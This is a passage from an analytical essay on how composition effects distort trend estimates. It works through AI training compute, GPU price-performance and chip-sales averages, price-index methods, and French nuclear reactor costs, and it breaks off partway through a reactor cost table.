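Whether this is a distortion depends on why the number rose. If developers trained ten times as many models, the largest one did grow faster than the typical one, and a forecast of the largest run should include that extra growth. If researchers only became better at recording models, the extra growth is an artefact. The largest models usually attract attention, so the first explanation probably matters more near the top. Under that explanation, the frontier's lead over typical models will stop widening if the number of new models levels off.

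Sorting by developer gives an independent check. Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the top models of three companies and found that training compute grew 5.3-fold a year for OpenAI, 4.9-fold for Google DeepMind and 7.1-fold for Meta AI. The intervals are wide (2.5 to 10.2 for OpenAI), but the estimated rates are at least as high as the rate for notable models overall. So the frontier rose partly because each of these companies was scaling up, and not only because big spenders replaced small ones.

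Narrowing the group doesn't always improve the estimate. Training compute for OpenAI's flagship GPT models alone grew 10.9-fold a year, but that estimate is based on only five models, and its interval runs from 4.0 to 62.6. Epoch AI considers OpenAI's full set of top models more representative.

### Two AlphaGo systems

Epoch AI found strong evidence that growth in frontier training compute slowed around 2018. It tentatively suggests that earlier AI experiments were small compared with the computing power already available, so developers could scale up quickly. On this account, runs above about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which take longer to build.

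The size of the slowdown depends heavily on two systems, AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master. Epoch AI's preferred estimate, which excludes both, is growth of 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Including them lowers the estimate to 3.3-fold. Compounded over five years, the two rates differ by about a factor of three.

The two AlphaGo systems affect this estimate, even though both date from before 2018, because Epoch AI fitted two line segments that have to meet. The systems raise the end of the first segment, so the second has to start higher and rise more slowly to reach the same models in 2024. If the line can jump at the break, the AlphaGo systems have much less influence.

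| | Segments that meet | Segments with a jump |
|---|---|---|
| With AlphaGo Master and Zero | 3.3 (2.8–4.1) | 4.4 (3.7–5.3) |
| Without them | 4.2 (3.6–4.9) | 4.8 (3.8–6.0) |

These are growth factors per year after the break, with 90% intervals. With the AlphaGo systems in the data, the fit with a jump is better supported, with a Bayesian information criterion 6 points lower. Without them, the fit without a jump is better supported, by 2 points. These better supported fits give 4.4-fold and 4.2-fold, while the 3.3-fold figure comes from the less well supported fit to its dataset. The disagreement over AlphaGo is therefore mostly about whether the line should have a jump.

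Removing the two systems also has a justification other than their size. Epoch AI describes them as untypical of modern machine learning because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. But it removed them as "compute outliers" and didn't state a rule that covers every game-playing system. A rule such as "leave out systems that generate their own training data" would be more defensible, but it could now exclude language models too. Developers also train those with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts.

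Trends through record-setting models are even more sensitive to which systems are included. Sevilla and colleagues counted seven systems from 2016 to 2022 that each used more compute than any before it. When they removed AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the number of records rose to nine, because several later models no longer had such a high record to beat. The doubling time fell from 8.5 months to 7.5 (their text describes the first figure as about a year). The interval for the 8.5-month estimate runs from 2.3 to 19.3 months. They caution against fitting trends to records in general, since a few expensive projects can dominate them.

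Starting the trend line later avoids the AlphaGo problem. A separate Epoch AI analysis of the running top 10 from 2018 onwards gives growth of 4.17-fold a year, with similar results for the top 5 and top 15. It also breaks the growth into faster hardware (1.41-fold a year), more chips (1.69-fold) and longer training (1.53-fold).

Multiplying those three gives only 3.65-fold growth, less than the direct estimate. The shortfall is a small composition effect. Developers don't publish every detail of every model, so each of the three trend lines covers a different set of models. When Epoch AI used only the models for which it knew all three, the product grew 4.27-fold, which agrees well with the direct estimate.

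### Language models catch up

The compute used to train notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024, more than twice as fast as for notable models overall. The period starts with the introduction of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Epoch AI argues that the faster rate mostly reflects a one-time change, which weakens the case for using it, even though language models are now the most important kind.

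Language models were at first trained with far less compute than the largest systems in other fields. As the field became more popular, developers gave language models a larger share of their existing computing power, and the models caught up. A group whose training compute grows 9.5-fold a year gains a factor of 2.3 a year on a frontier that grows 4.2-fold, so it can close a tenfold gap in under three years. Once the group's largest models are the largest of any kind, further growth has to come from larger budgets, better chips or longer training.

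The data fit this account. In the running top 10 of language models, growth slowed to roughly 5.0-fold a year in about June 2020, close to the launch of GPT-3. The 90% interval for that date runs from April 2019 to December 2021. The new rate is also uncertain. If the fitted line is allowed to jump at the break, growth afterwards is 6.7-fold a year, and Epoch AI accepts that the evidence is consistent with up to 7-fold. Continuing the 9.5-fold trend for five years would give a forecast 25 times higher than using 5-fold growth.

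The slowdown doesn't show up among notable language models as a whole, where a single straight line fits best. This is weak evidence against a slowdown, because including small models raises the mean squared error around the trend almost sixfold, which makes a change of slope among the largest models easy to miss.

Unlike a group that arrives late at a higher level, language models started low, and the fitted growth rate of 9.5-fold a year within the group was correct. Even so, a forecaster who split the data by domain would have projected the wrong rate for the years after 2020. The pooled frontier, which passed from image classifiers to game-playing systems to language models, was a steadier guide because it measured how much compute developers were able and willing to use for their largest runs.

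### When the most capable models are not the largest

Epoch AI's dashboard of November 2026 still puts the growth in training compute for language models at 5-fold a year since 2020, now for the top five models by compute. A summary of Epoch AI's findings from September 2026 gives a 90% interval of 4-fold to 6-fold and lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Between GPT-4 (March 2023, about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP) and Grok 4 (July 2025), the largest known run grew about 4-fold a year.

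Epoch AI's pooled trend for models since 2010 is 4.4-fold growth a year, so by 2026 the pooled and frontier rates were close. A forecaster who only wants to predict the size of the largest run can use either rate without much harm, as long as the line starts from the largest runs.

But many people follow compute to predict what AI models can do, and for that purpose the top five models by compute may be the wrong population. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains how GPT-5 became better than GPT-4.5 at many tasks, probably with less training compute. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as for the training that follows. Then they found that additional training in reasoning greatly improved performance. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, a model with this training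 could match another's performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. OpenAI produced GPT-5 by applying this training to a smaller model than GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI adds that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, which is growth of at most 1.55-fold a year. Growth of 5-fold a year would give a 56-fold increase over the same period. The two rates are compatible because the models with the most compute weren't always the best. For example, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times the compute of GPT-4 but didn't clearly outperform competitors' best models.

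Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. Once post-training made up a large part of the total, increasing it further would also increase the total, and growth would return to roughly the old trend.

#### Anthropic's disclosure

Figures that Anthropic released in December 2026 suggest the gap had lasted longer than that, at least at one company. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the company's record of pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any further training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new standards of performance, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

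That is less than five times the compute of GPT-4, about three and a half years later. Compute for these models therefore grew at most about 1.6-fold a year after GPT-4, close to the upper limit of 1.55-fold implied by Epoch AI's remark about the earlier models. At the largest-run trend of 5-fold a year, it would have grown about 280-fold.

Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that "most" models in the disclosure could exclude the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, which may well be above 10²⁶. If they are, the compute used to train Anthropic's most capable models could still be growing much faster than 1.6-fold a year. According to backslashN, the disclosed figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic didn't reach it by leaving out the later stages of training.

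Radar Digital's other figures show how much capability can improve without better pre-training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training result than the reasoning model o3 but scored lower, at 137 against 149. The comparison between companies is imprecise because they measure loss on different text and the capability tests used different settings for different models.

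#### What this means for forecasts

If the models trained with the most compute are not the most capable, there are two frontiers, and each needs its own trend line. To learn how much compute the best models use, a researcher should first pick them by performance and then look up their compute. If the researcher instead picks the largest models and assumes they are the best, the sample will show that the best models use the most compute, whether or not that is true. Predicting capability also requires an estimate of how much performance developers get from each unit of compute, because that can rise quickly even when training runs don't grow.

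The main obstacle is missing data. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude. Nesov had guessed about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the Opus 4 models and now thinks several were below 10²⁶.

Errors of that size can affect the slope. Suppose estimates for the top five language models were accurate in 2020 but grew steadily too high, reaching three times the true values by 2026. The measured slope would be too high by 0.08 OOM a year, and reported growth of 5-fold a year would really be 4.2-fold. There is no evidence that the errors are that large for every company, but the usual confidence interval wouldn't reveal them, because it assumes that estimates are as likely to be too low as too high.

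The same gap weakens legal thresholds that use compute to identify the most capable models. McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP can miss some of them, and that Anthropic had recommended since June 2026 that regulators lower it to 10²⁵. A forecast of how many models will pass 10²⁶ can be accurate and still leave out models the regulator cares about. backslashN worries about a similar problem with international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, and that the most capable models may still need more than 10²⁶.

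A company can also have a large compute budget even if its training runs are small. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This money pays for experiments and serving customers as well as final training runs, but nearly all the trends above count only the final run. GPT-5's final run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's total development, including experiments, probably used more.

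## Worked example: the performance and price of chips

Better chips account for part of the growth in training compute, and estimates of how quickly chips improve also vary widely, with published doubling times for performance ranging from 0.8 to 3.8 years. The estimate depends on which chips a study includes, how it measures their performance, and whether it gives a chip that sold a few thousand units the same weight as one that sold millions.

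### Three lines through one set of GPUs

In a 2022 study for Epoch AI, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu collected the prices and specifications of 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. They measured price-performance as the peak number of 32-bit operations per second for each dollar of purchase price. They fitted one line to all the GPUs and separate lines to two subsets.

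| GPUs | Number | Doubling time (years) | 95% interval | Growth a year | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 470 | 2.46 | 2.24–2.72 | 33% | 17-fold |
| Used in machine learning | 26 | 2.07 | 1.54–3.13 | 40% | 28-fold |
| Best price-performance in each month | 57 | 2.95 | 2.54–3.52 | 26% | 10-fold |

The rows overlap because both subsets come from the 470 GPUs and a GPU can belong to both. The slope for all GPUs is therefore not a weighted average of the other two, and the usual test for a difference between independent samples doesn't apply. The machine-learning estimate is also imprecise, and its interval contains both of the other estimates.

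Hobbhahn and Besiroglu doubt that the chips used in machine learning improved faster. In their data, the older ones have average price-performance and the newest are among the best. If laboratories spend more over time on getting the best GPUs, a trend line through the GPUs they chose rises faster than the chips improve. The shift doesn't have to be large, because the two slopes are 0.146 and 0.122 OOM a year, a difference that adds up to a factor of 2.3 over fifteen years. Laboratories that started with average GPUs and ended with GPUs that were 2.3 times as good for the money as the average at that time would produce the steeper line without any faster progress in hardware.

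Those laboratories did get more for their money, so the steeper line describes their past fairly, but it is a poor forecast because a buyer who already has the best chips can't move further up the range. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu recommend a doubling time of about 2.5 years.

The price-performance line through each month's best GPU is shallower than the line through all GPUs, so the best GPU's lead over the typical one roughly halved during the period. In training compute, the frontier grew at least as fast as the rest under Epoch AI's newer definition, but that pattern does not hold for GPU price-performance.

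A follow-up, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), compared 47 chips used in notable machine-learning experiments with 1,948 other GPUs. Raw 32-bit performance doubled every 2.3 years in both groups, but the machine-learning chips were consistently more powerful. They delivered less 32-bit performance per dollar than the others, even though laboratories buy many of them. According to the study, 32-bit performance is biased against these chips because it leaves out the parts that perform most machine-learning computation.

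### Number formats and Huang's law

A chip can do more operations per second if each number has fewer bits, though the results are less accurate. Since 2017, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have also had tensor cores, units that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Epoch AI's 2023 study compared speeds on the same chip and found that tensor cores using a shortened 32-bit format were on average about 5 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. They were about 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers, 13 times with 8-bit integers and 18 times with 4-bit integers. Gains of that size equal roughly five to ten years of progress at the 32-bit rate, but a buyer gets each of them only once.

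These one-time gains are a large part of "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang. A 2024 version compares the P100 chip of 2016, which could do 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second, with the B200 of 2024, which could do 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second. That is a thousandfold gain in eight years, or 138% a year. The B200 figure also includes sparsity support, which doubles the theoretical speed when at least half of the numbers are zeros in a certain pattern.

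Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, object that this mixes number formats and rests on only five GPUs. Their rule of thumb is that halving the number of bits doubles the speed, which makes it possible to split up the gain:

1,053 ≈ 2 (sparsity) × 4 (16 bits to 4 bits) × 132 (everything else)

A 132-fold gain in eight years is growth of 84% a year, with a doubling time of 1.1 years instead of 0.8. The gains behind the factor of 4 can't continue for long, because a 4-bit number can be halved only twice before it reaches the minimum of one bit.

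Del Sozzo and colleagues use all 102 GPUs in their dataset and keep the number format fixed. They find that 16-bit performance grew 62% a year and 32-bit performance grew 51%. Their highest estimate, for 16-bit performance with sparsity, is 73% a year, so Huang's law gives nearly double that rate.

Del Sozzo and colleagues' 16-bit line still includes some one-time gains. They use 32-bit performance for the earlier chips, because Nvidia's data-centre GPUs had no hardware for 16-bit arithmetic before 2016, and tensor-core performance from 2017. Epoch AI separates ordinary from tensor performance and finds that 16-bit performance grew only 36% a year.

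From 2007 to 2025, the gap between 62% and 36% compounds to a factor of 24. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, the last chip in the series, can do 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second on its tensor cores and 80 trillion ordinary 32-bit ones, a ratio of 28. The switch to tensor cores and 16-bit numbers is therefore large enough to explain most of the disagreement. The two studies also cover different chips, since Epoch AI's data include 170 devices from several makers.

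Del Sozzo and colleagues defend pooling the two kinds of unit on the grounds that they compete for space on the same chip, and Nvidia can give up one to get more of the other. That is a good reason to pool them when measuring how fast a chip can do 16-bit arithmetic with either kind of unit. But using the rate of 62% a year as a forecast means assuming that something as useful as the tensor core will come along again. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends will continue at these rates, partly because smaller number formats and multi-chip packages may soon bring diminishing returns.

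### Why one class of chip can still contain several trends

Del Sozzo and colleagues leave out gaming and workstation GPUs because these are designed partly for graphics, which adds variation unrelated to computing. They also think new designs are more likely to appear first in expensive products, so data-centre GPUs show innovation better. Nvidia sells more than 90% of data-centre GPUs, so the line describes what most companies that use AI can buy.

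Even this narrow class contains groups with very different slopes. Scientific computing often needs 64-bit numbers, and some of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have far more 64-bit units than others. Del Sozzo and colleagues divide the GPUs by the number of these units in each processor block. 64-bit performance doubled every 2.05 years in the 66 GPUs with more than eight units per block, and every 3.79 years in the 33 with eight or fewer.

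Splitting the chips by their number of 64-bit units is close to splitting them by the outcome, because those units do the 64-bit work. But it is more defensible than splitting them by their residuals, since the designs differ. Two chips from the same 2020 generation have 32 and 2 of these units per block.

Forecasting from the faster group is risky. Nvidia's 64-bit performance peaked in 2022 with the H100. Its top chip of 2025, the B300, has so few 64-bit units that it falls into the slower group, so the drop doesn't appear in the faster group's trend line. A laboratory that relied on a doubling every two years would have been badly surprised. By 2025, AMD's best chip had 63 times the 64-bit performance of Nvidia's.

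#### Two kinds of memory

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs use one of two kinds of memory. GDDR, which gaming GPUs also use, is cheaper. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) arrived in 2016 and can move data to the processor much faster. Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted trend lines to the GPUs with each kind of memory and to both groups together.

| Growth a year | GDDR only | HBM only | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
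| Memory size | 18.1% | 31.8% | 23.4% |
| Memory bandwidth | 12.7% | 26.8% | 22.6% |
| Memory size per dollar | 11.4% | between 9.0% and 11.4% | 9.0% |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 4.6% | between 4.6% and 7.8% | 7.8% |

In the top two rows, the joint slope lies between the GDDR and HBM slopes, but it is closer to the GDDR slope for memory size and closer to the HBM slope for bandwidth. This is because the first HBM chips had more than twice the bandwidth of the best GDDR chip of the previous generation (732 against 333 gigabytes a second), which makes the joint line for bandwidth steeper. But they had only half as much memory (16 gigabytes against 32), which makes the joint line for size shallower.

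In the bottom two rows, the joint slope lies outside the range of the separate slopes. HBM chips are newer and cost more, but they tend to offer more bandwidth per dollar than GDDR chips, so the joint line for bandwidth per dollar is steeper than either group's own line. For memory size, the joint line is shallower than both, as happens when the later group offers less memory per dollar. The differences are only a few percentage points a year, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found prices for just 41 GDDR and 27 HBM chips. Still, nearly all top-end chips now on sale use HBM, and anyone who used the joint line to forecast their progress would expect bandwidth per dollar to grow faster than it has within either technology.

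The price of each year's most powerful data-centre GPU rose 22.7% a year, compared with 14.8% for the whole set. Its performance grew only slightly faster than the whole set's, so its 16-bit and 32-bit performance per dollar grew 2 to 3 percentage points a year more slowly.

### Counting dollars instead of models

All of these studies count each model once. Epoch AI's 2026 analysis of chip sales, which gives the growth rate of 49% a year for what the average dollar buys, counts dollars. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the total performance of the AI chips sold by the total spending on them. This is the same as averaging the chips' price-performance, weighted by their shares of spending:

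average = *s*₁*p*₁ + *s*₂*p*₂ + …

where *s* is a chip's share of spending and *p* is its performance per dollar. The data cover 24 chips from 2023 to the end of 2025, in constant 2025 dollars. The 90% interval for growth runs from 36% to 66% a year. An earlier figure for leading AI chips, from Epoch AI's hardware database, was 30% a year.

Epoch AI measures performance as operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers used, a score that US export rules also use. A chip that does twice as many operations per second as another, on numbers half as long, gets the same score, so this measure avoids most of the problem with Huang's law.

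Growth was 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as Blackwell chips came to make up most sales. The quarterly averages below are calculated from Epoch AI's sales table and scaled so that the H100 at its 2025 price equals 1.

| Quarter | Blackwell's share of spending | Average performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 Q3 | 0% | 1.03 |
| 2024 Q4 | 20% | 1.29 |
| 2025 Q1 | 47% | 1.60 |
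| 2025 Q2 | 60% | 1.96 |
| 2025 Q3 | 72% | 2.27 |
| 2025 Q4 | 79% | 2.32 |

#### Splitting up the rise

The average rose by 1.29 in five quarters, from 1.03 to 2.32, yet hardly any single chip improved.

| Chip | Share of spending, 2024 Q3 | Share of spending, 2025 Q4 | Performance per dollar, 2024 Q3 | Performance per dollar, 2025 Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 71% | 1% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
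| Nvidia H20 | 11% | none | 0.31 | |
| Nvidia GB200 (Blackwell) | none | 26% | | 1.76 |
| Nvidia GB300 (Blackwell) | none | 53% | | 2.33 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1% | 2% | 4.23 | 4.38 |
| Google TPU v6e | 0.5% | 3% | 5.68 | 5.88 |
| All others | 17% | 15% | 1.70 | 2.42 |

We can estimate how much of the rise comes from changes in the same chips by holding the shares at their 2024 Q3 values and changing only the performance per dollar. The H100 and H200 then add 0.71 × 0.10 = 0.07, the "all others" row adds 0.17 × 0.72 = 0.12, and the remaining chips add almost nothing. The total is 0.20, or 15% of the rise. With the 2025 Q4 shares, the total is 0.12, or 9%. So about nine tenths of the rise comes from new chips and shifting shares. Even the remaining tenth is mostly in the "all others" row, which is itself a mixture of chips whose proportions were changing.

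The size of this apparently very large composition effect depends on how finely the chips are divided. If the four Nvidia chips in the table are treated as one group, that group's average rose from 0.82 to 2.13, while its share of spending stayed at about 80%. Changes within groups then account for nine tenths of the overall rise, and shifts between groups account for one tenth.

Both splits are valid. A chip's design is fixed once it is on sale, so if every chip is its own group, only price can change within a group, and all technical progress counts as a composition effect. If each company is a group, the arrival of Blackwell counts as an improvement within Nvidia's group. The split by company is more useful for forecasting what a dollar will buy, because the switch to new chips is part of the progress, as it was with transistors.

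#### Which part is progress

Most of the rise is real. The H100 and the Blackwell chips come from the same company, and both are priced at what outside customers pay. A dollar spent on Blackwell buys about twice as much performance as one spent on the H100. Epoch AI explains the longer trend the same way. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but is roughly 200 times as powerful. It therefore gives about 37 times the performance per dollar, which is also a rise of 49% a year over nine years.

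Some of the rise occurred because the H20 dropped out of the average, not because chips improved. The H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia designed mainly for export under US controls. It offered only about a third of the H100's performance per dollar, and buyers in restricted countries chose it because of the law. Without it, the average for 2024 Q3 would have been 1.12 instead of 1.03.

The number format still matters a little. Del Sozzo and colleagues list the B300, a close relative of the GB300, at 14,000 trillion operations a second with 4-bit numbers and 4,500 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Multiplying by the number of bits gives scores of 56,000 and 36,000. The P100 scores about 300 on the same scale, so "roughly 200 times" as powerful fits only the 4-bit figure. For models that need 8 or 16 bits, the GB300's value on Epoch AI's scale would therefore be about 1.5 instead of 2.33, which is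 lower than the older GB200's. The average for 2025 Q4 would be about 1.9. The annual gain over the nine years since the P100 would drop from 49% to about 42%, close to the 41% that Del Sozzo and colleagues find for 16-bit performance per dollar.

#### Two kinds of price

The Google and Amazon chips look like very good value, partly because their prices are measured differently. For Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, Epoch AI uses the price that outside customers pay, which includes the designer's profit. Google and Amazon had their chips made mainly to use in their own data centres and to rent out, so Epoch AI uses what they paid their manufacturing partners. An outside buyer would probably have paid more.

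So far this has had little effect on the growth rate. If the true price of the TPU v6e and Trainium2 were twice as high, the average would have risen from 1.02 to 2.22 instead of from 1.03 to 2.32. Both chips are simply too small a part of spending to matter much. (Older and newer Google chips are in the "all others" row, so this test doesn't cover every case.)

It could matter much more in future. If a tenth of all spending moved from the GB300 to the TPU v6e, the average would rise by 15%. If the TPU's price were doubled, the same move would raise the average by less than 3%. Most of the apparent gain would come from replacing a price that includes Nvidia's profit with one that excludes Google's. Google and its partner Broadcom have begun to sell TPUs to outside customers, which should eventually provide comparable prices.

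#### What fixed prices hide

Epoch AI has to estimate most prices, because large buyers negotiate privately. It uses one price per chip for the whole period, except for the H100 and H200, which it prices at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. The small gains for Trainium2 and the TPU v6e come only from general inflation, which makes a constant price fall over time when converted to 2025 dollars. The finding that individual chips barely changed is therefore partly a result of assuming constant prices.

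Suppose that sellers had instead cut the price of the H100 until, by late 2025, it offered as much performance per dollar as the GB300. The average for 2025 Q4 would be almost the same, 2.34 instead of 2.32, because hardly anybody was still buying H100s. But the split between price cuts and new chips would change a lot. Weighted by the shares of 2024 Q3, the part of the rise that comes from changes in the same chips would go from 15% to 87%.

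Errors in the price of the newest chips affect the average directly. If shortages had pushed the real price of the GB200 and GB300 a fifth above Epoch AI's estimate, the average for 2025 Q4 would be 2.01. The prices also cover only the chip or its module, not the rest of the server.

The quarterly figures also suggest that this burst of growth was nearly over by the end of 2025. The average rose only 2.5% in the last quarter. Moving all the remaining GB200 spending to the GB300 would add 6%. Beyond that, growth depends on a new generation of chips, a price cut or a larger share for chips like Google's. The interval of 36% to 66% doesn't reflect this slowdown, because it comes from resampling twelve quarters in which most of the growth came from a single change of generation.

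### How price statisticians deal with a changing mix

Government statisticians have the same problem when they measure inflation. An average price can rise because goods became more expensive or because people bought better ones. A unit value is total spending divided by the number of items sold, and a unit value index tracks it over time. Unit-value bias is the error that comes from treating this index as a measure of price changes when the mix of goods has also changed.

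Silver's *An Index Number Formula Problem* gives a small example. Goods A and B cost 10 and 12 in both periods. Buyers take six of each in the first period, then eight of A and four of B in the second, so the average price falls 3%, from 11 to 10.67. If A and B are the same product from two different shops, buyers are paying 3% less for it. If they are different products, no price has changed and the right answer is zero. As with Simpson's paradox, the numbers alone aren't enough to determine which answer is right.

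Haltiwanger, Jarmin and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted Unit Value Index*, show that a unit value index splits exactly into parts:

change in average price = price changes of the same goods + shifts between continuing goods + (arrival of new goods − departure of old ones)

A matched-model index measures how the prices of the same goods change, comparing only models that were on sale in both periods. In trend-line terms, it is a within-group slope in which each model is its own group.

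The bias can be serious in practice. Many countries have used unit values from customs records to track import and export prices because they are cheap to collect. An IMF working paper, *Do Unit Value Export, Import, and Terms of Trade Indices Represent* (2007), found substantial bias in them and argued for surveys of businesses instead. An OECD paper, *Using unit value indices as proxies for international merchandise trade prices*, however, found that improved unit values closely follow other price measures for broad categories of goods, even high-tech ones, although they can't capture changes in quality or in the mix within a customs code. This offers some reassurance about broad totals, but a table of AI chips covers a narrow category in which quality changes very quickly.

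#### Applying both methods to the chip table

The inverse of Epoch AI's measure is a unit value, the average price in dollars of a unit of performance. Because this price is per unit of performance instead of per chip, it already adjusts for quality. Haltiwanger and colleagues call this kind of measure a quality-adjusted unit value index. From 2024 Q3 to 2025 Q4, the average price of a unit of performance fell by 56%.

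A matched-model index of the chips listed by name would show a fall of only 10%. It would consist almost entirely of the H100 and H200, since the H20 was no longer on sale and neither Blackwell chip had arrived in 2024 Q3. It would miss the period's largest improvement because it came in a new product.

The unit value has a different weakness, since it is right only if the performance score is all buyers care about. If it were, and they could buy any chip at the listed price, nobody would have bought a GB300 when a TPU v6e gave 2.5 times as much performance per dollar. Part of that gap comes from the difference in price bases, and part probably comes from software, memory and networking, which the score leaves out.

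How statisticians define a single product affects the size of both errors. A broad definition can cause unit-value bias, while a narrow one leaves new models with nothing to be compared with. For this reason, Lamboray assesses the two biases together in a paper on price indexes from shops' scanner data.

#### The case of Intel's processors

A hedonic index uses a regression to estimate how much buyers pay for quality, then measures how the price of a given quality changes, so it doesn't need to match identical models. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) used this method to investigate why microprocessor prices seemed to be falling more slowly even though processors kept getting better. According to the US Producer Price Index, a government measure of the prices that producers receive, microprocessor prices fell 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 but only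 6% a year from 2009 to 2013.

They found that a change in Intel's price lists explained this. Intel cut the price of every desktop processor introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year of its release, but did so for only about 20% of those introduced from 2010 to 2012. The government's index is a matched-model index, so it stops moving when list prices do, however good the new models are.

Byrne and colleagues had performance scores for 177 Intel desktop processors, from standard tests of everyday tasks such as word processing and speech recognition. For each pair of neighbouring years they fitted

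ln(price) = *a* + *b* ln(performance) + *d* × (1 in the later year, 0 in the earlier)

The coefficient *d* is the change in log price at a given level of performance. From 2009 to 2013 the four values of *d* average −0.54. Since *e* to the power −0.54 is 0.58, the price of a given level of performance fell by 42% a year.

| Average change in price a year | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
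| Producer Price Index (matched models) | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Hedonic, test performance, first year of each model's sales | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Hedonic, test performance, all list prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Hedonic, technical specifications, first year of each model's sales | −41% | −18% | −14% |

Compounded over the last four years, the official index fell by 22%, while the preferred hedonic index, which uses only the first year of each model's sales, fell by 89%.

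Byrne and colleagues prefer early prices because a chip's list price becomes less informative as the chip ages. Intel may have given large buyers growing discounts that the list didn't show, or it may have kept old chips at full price, in which case few people bought them. Without sales figures for individual models, a regression on all list prices gives an unpopular old chip the same weight as a popular new one. Epoch AI's data have the same problem with list prices, but they don't give unpopular old chips too much weight, since chips drop out of the average when people stop buying them.

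The value of *b* was about 2.6 in most years after 2006, so a processor with twice the performance cost about six times as much. Measuring performance per dollar implicitly sets *b* to 1, which values a chip that is twice as fast at exactly twice the price. When the fastest chips carry such a premium, performance per dollar falls if buyers switch to them and rises if buyers switch to slower chips, even if no price changes.

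The accuracy of a hedonic index depends on its measure of quality. For 2009–2013, the estimated price fall is 42% a year using test scores but 14% using technical specifications. One of those specifications is clock speed, the number of basic cycles a chip completes per second. Clock speed stopped rising after 2004 because faster chips ran too hot, and Intel improved performance in other ways, such as putting several processors on one chip. A regression that relied largely on clock speed therefore wrongly indicated that quality had stalled.

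Peak operations per second could become just as misleading for AI chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Unless the peak figure reflects whatever made newer chips better at running agents, growth in peak performance per dollar understates what people who run agents get for their money.

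## Worked example: the costs of nuclear reactors and batteries

Reactor costs often change by only a few percent a year, so a composition effect is more likely to reverse their trend than the trend in a fast-growing quantity such as training compute. The French nuclear programme is a good place to look for a reversal because one state-owned utility, Électricité de France (EDF), built 58 reactors in a known order of sizes and designs.

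### Two estimates of French costs

EDF built its reactors in six series. Each reactor in the first three series (CP0, CP1 and CP2) has a capacity of about 900 megawatts (MW), each in the next two (P4 and P'4) about 1,300 MW, and each in the last (N4) about 1,450 MW.

*The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (Grubler, 2010) described the programme as a case of "negative learning by doing", in which costs rise with experience. No public record at the time gave the cost of each reactor, so Grubler inferred the costs from EDF's total annual construction spending. The method, explained in Grubler's earlier report *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (2009), assumes that spending on a reactor rises to a peak partway through construction and then falls. It uses this pattern to estimate how much capacity EDF was in effect building each year, then divides the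 year's spending by that capacity to get a cost per kilowatt. By this estimate, the last reactors cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as the early ones, after inflation. Because the method starts from yearly totals, it can't reliably show whether costs rose within each reactor series or only from one series to the next.

In 2012 France's national audit office, the Cour des Comptes, published the actual construction costs. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2015), in *Revisiting the Costs Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power*, used them to show that costs had risen only 1.5-fold between the first and last units, Fessenheim (1978) and Civaux (2002). That figure depends on the end points, because Chooz, completed two years before Civaux, cost almost twice as much per kilowatt as Fessenheim.

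A working paper with almost the same title, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (2012), lists the audited costs for 29 pairs of reactors. The table compares the average for each series with the estimates in Grubler's *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program* (2012).

| Series | Pairs | Audited cost (2010 euros per kW) | Audited cost, CP0 = 1 | Grubler's estimate, CP0 = 1 |
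|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 3 | 874 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
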